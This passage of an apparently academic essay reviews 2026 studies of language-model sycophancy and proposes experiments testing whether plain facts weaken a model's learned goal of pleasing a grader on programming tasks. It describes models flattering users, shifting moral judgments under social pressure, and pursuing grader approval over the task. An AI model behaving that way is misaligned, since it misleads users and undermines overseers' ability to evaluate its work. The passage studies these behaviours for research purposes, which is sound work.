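| The user will never see the answer | No difference | Less revision | Little difference |
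| The facts are relevant but rarely change minds in human writing | Revision | Revision only if the user wants it | Little revision |

On factual questions, the user's approval seems to influence models' answers less than one might expect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, responded to suggested wrong answers. The models accepted a suggestion more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was only the user's belief, and acceptance rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a reliable source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference.

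The models that yielded least to users were also the least likely to accept good corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, which was correct half the time, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that contributed to yielding to users. This also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, so the two behaviors partly share a mechanism. A model trained to resist pressure might therefore keep its goal after learning the facts because it had become harder to influence in general.

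Models may respond differently to moral questions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged people's conduct in replies to those people and in independent evaluations of the same conduct. Every model's judgments differed significantly between the two, and its replies were more agreeable or noncommittal. Wording alone also shifted six models' positions in *SWAY* (2026), where questions presupposed a particular answer but added no facts or arguments. Prompting the models to reason about the opposite presupposition removed most of the effect, while instructing them to resist sometimes made it worse.

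The best evidence for imitation comes from *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. The models answered on a seven-point scale and were then shown other views. Like people in classic psychology experiments, they generally moved toward views near their own and resisted distant ones. In 157 trials where the suggested position was four or more points away, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to it. Models also gave more weight to a view presented as their own earlier answer. The more capable models resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. The effect of distance didn't appear on a small set of factual questions.

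These patterns don't establish imitation, because a careful reasoner might also distrust an extreme view and treat unanimity as better evidence than a split. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that two small models, before being trained as assistants, already accepted the user's framing of open-ended questions in 91 and 94 percent of scored responses but validated the user in only 37 and 47 percent. After training on example answers, validation rose to 81 and 84 percent. Accepting the user's framing therefore seems to come from the original training text, while much of the validation comes from the later examples. The early figures are less certain because the researchers could score only about a third of the responses.

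A goal revision that a model learned by imitating people can still count under Brandt's theory, because Brandt's test is whether a desire would survive exposure to the facts. But an imitated revision may depend on the context in which the facts appear. If the model drops its goal in a soul-searching conversation but pursues it when the same facts appear in a technical log, the facts alone were not enough to change the goal.

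### An experiment in conversation

Researchers could test this by showing the grader-pleasing model, in a conversation, a plain record of the same value-free facts that the proposed documents would contain. The record would name no authority, and nobody would ask the model to reconsider. The record would repeat the facts in different orders and forms, such as tables, logs and worked examples. Beforehand, the researchers would check that the model used the facts correctly in unrelated calculations.

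Other runs would replace the record with neutral text of the same length and format, perhaps about a river's water levels. A third set would leave out the facts and have a user say how much they hope the model will stop caring about the grader. A fourth would contain facts favorable to the grader, such as a high rate of agreement with programmers. If favorable and unfavorable facts weakened the goal equally, their content would probably not be the cause. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) similarly tests whether models respond more to pressure that improves their moral judgments than to pressure that worsens them.

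As in the o3 experiments, the score would be the gap in behavior on programming tasks between two copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences. If the gap were 80 percentage points at first, 72 after the river text and 50 after the facts, the facts would account for 22 points of the decline. The researchers would need many runs per task, since some of the model's choices vary even without new information.

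They would then clear the context and repeat the tasks. With the same weights and no saved notes, the gap should return to about 80 points. If it didn't, something in the setup would have stored the conversation.

Finally, the researchers would fine-tune separate copies of the model on the factual and neutral conversations, then test each copy with an empty context. The transcripts include the model's own replies, and training on those would teach it by example to follow the grader less. One version should therefore train the model to predict only the factual record. If that alone weakened the goal, the information would have had a lasting effect. If the goal weakened only when the training included the replies, the model would have learned from its own example, which is closer to counterconditioning than to Brandt's procedure.

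Researchers could run a parallel experiment on people, using a preference they had instilled, such as the liking for invented brands. One group would read plain facts about how they had acquired the preference, while a control group read about the river. Researchers can't clear a person's context, so they would have to wait a few weeks and then see which brand each person chose.
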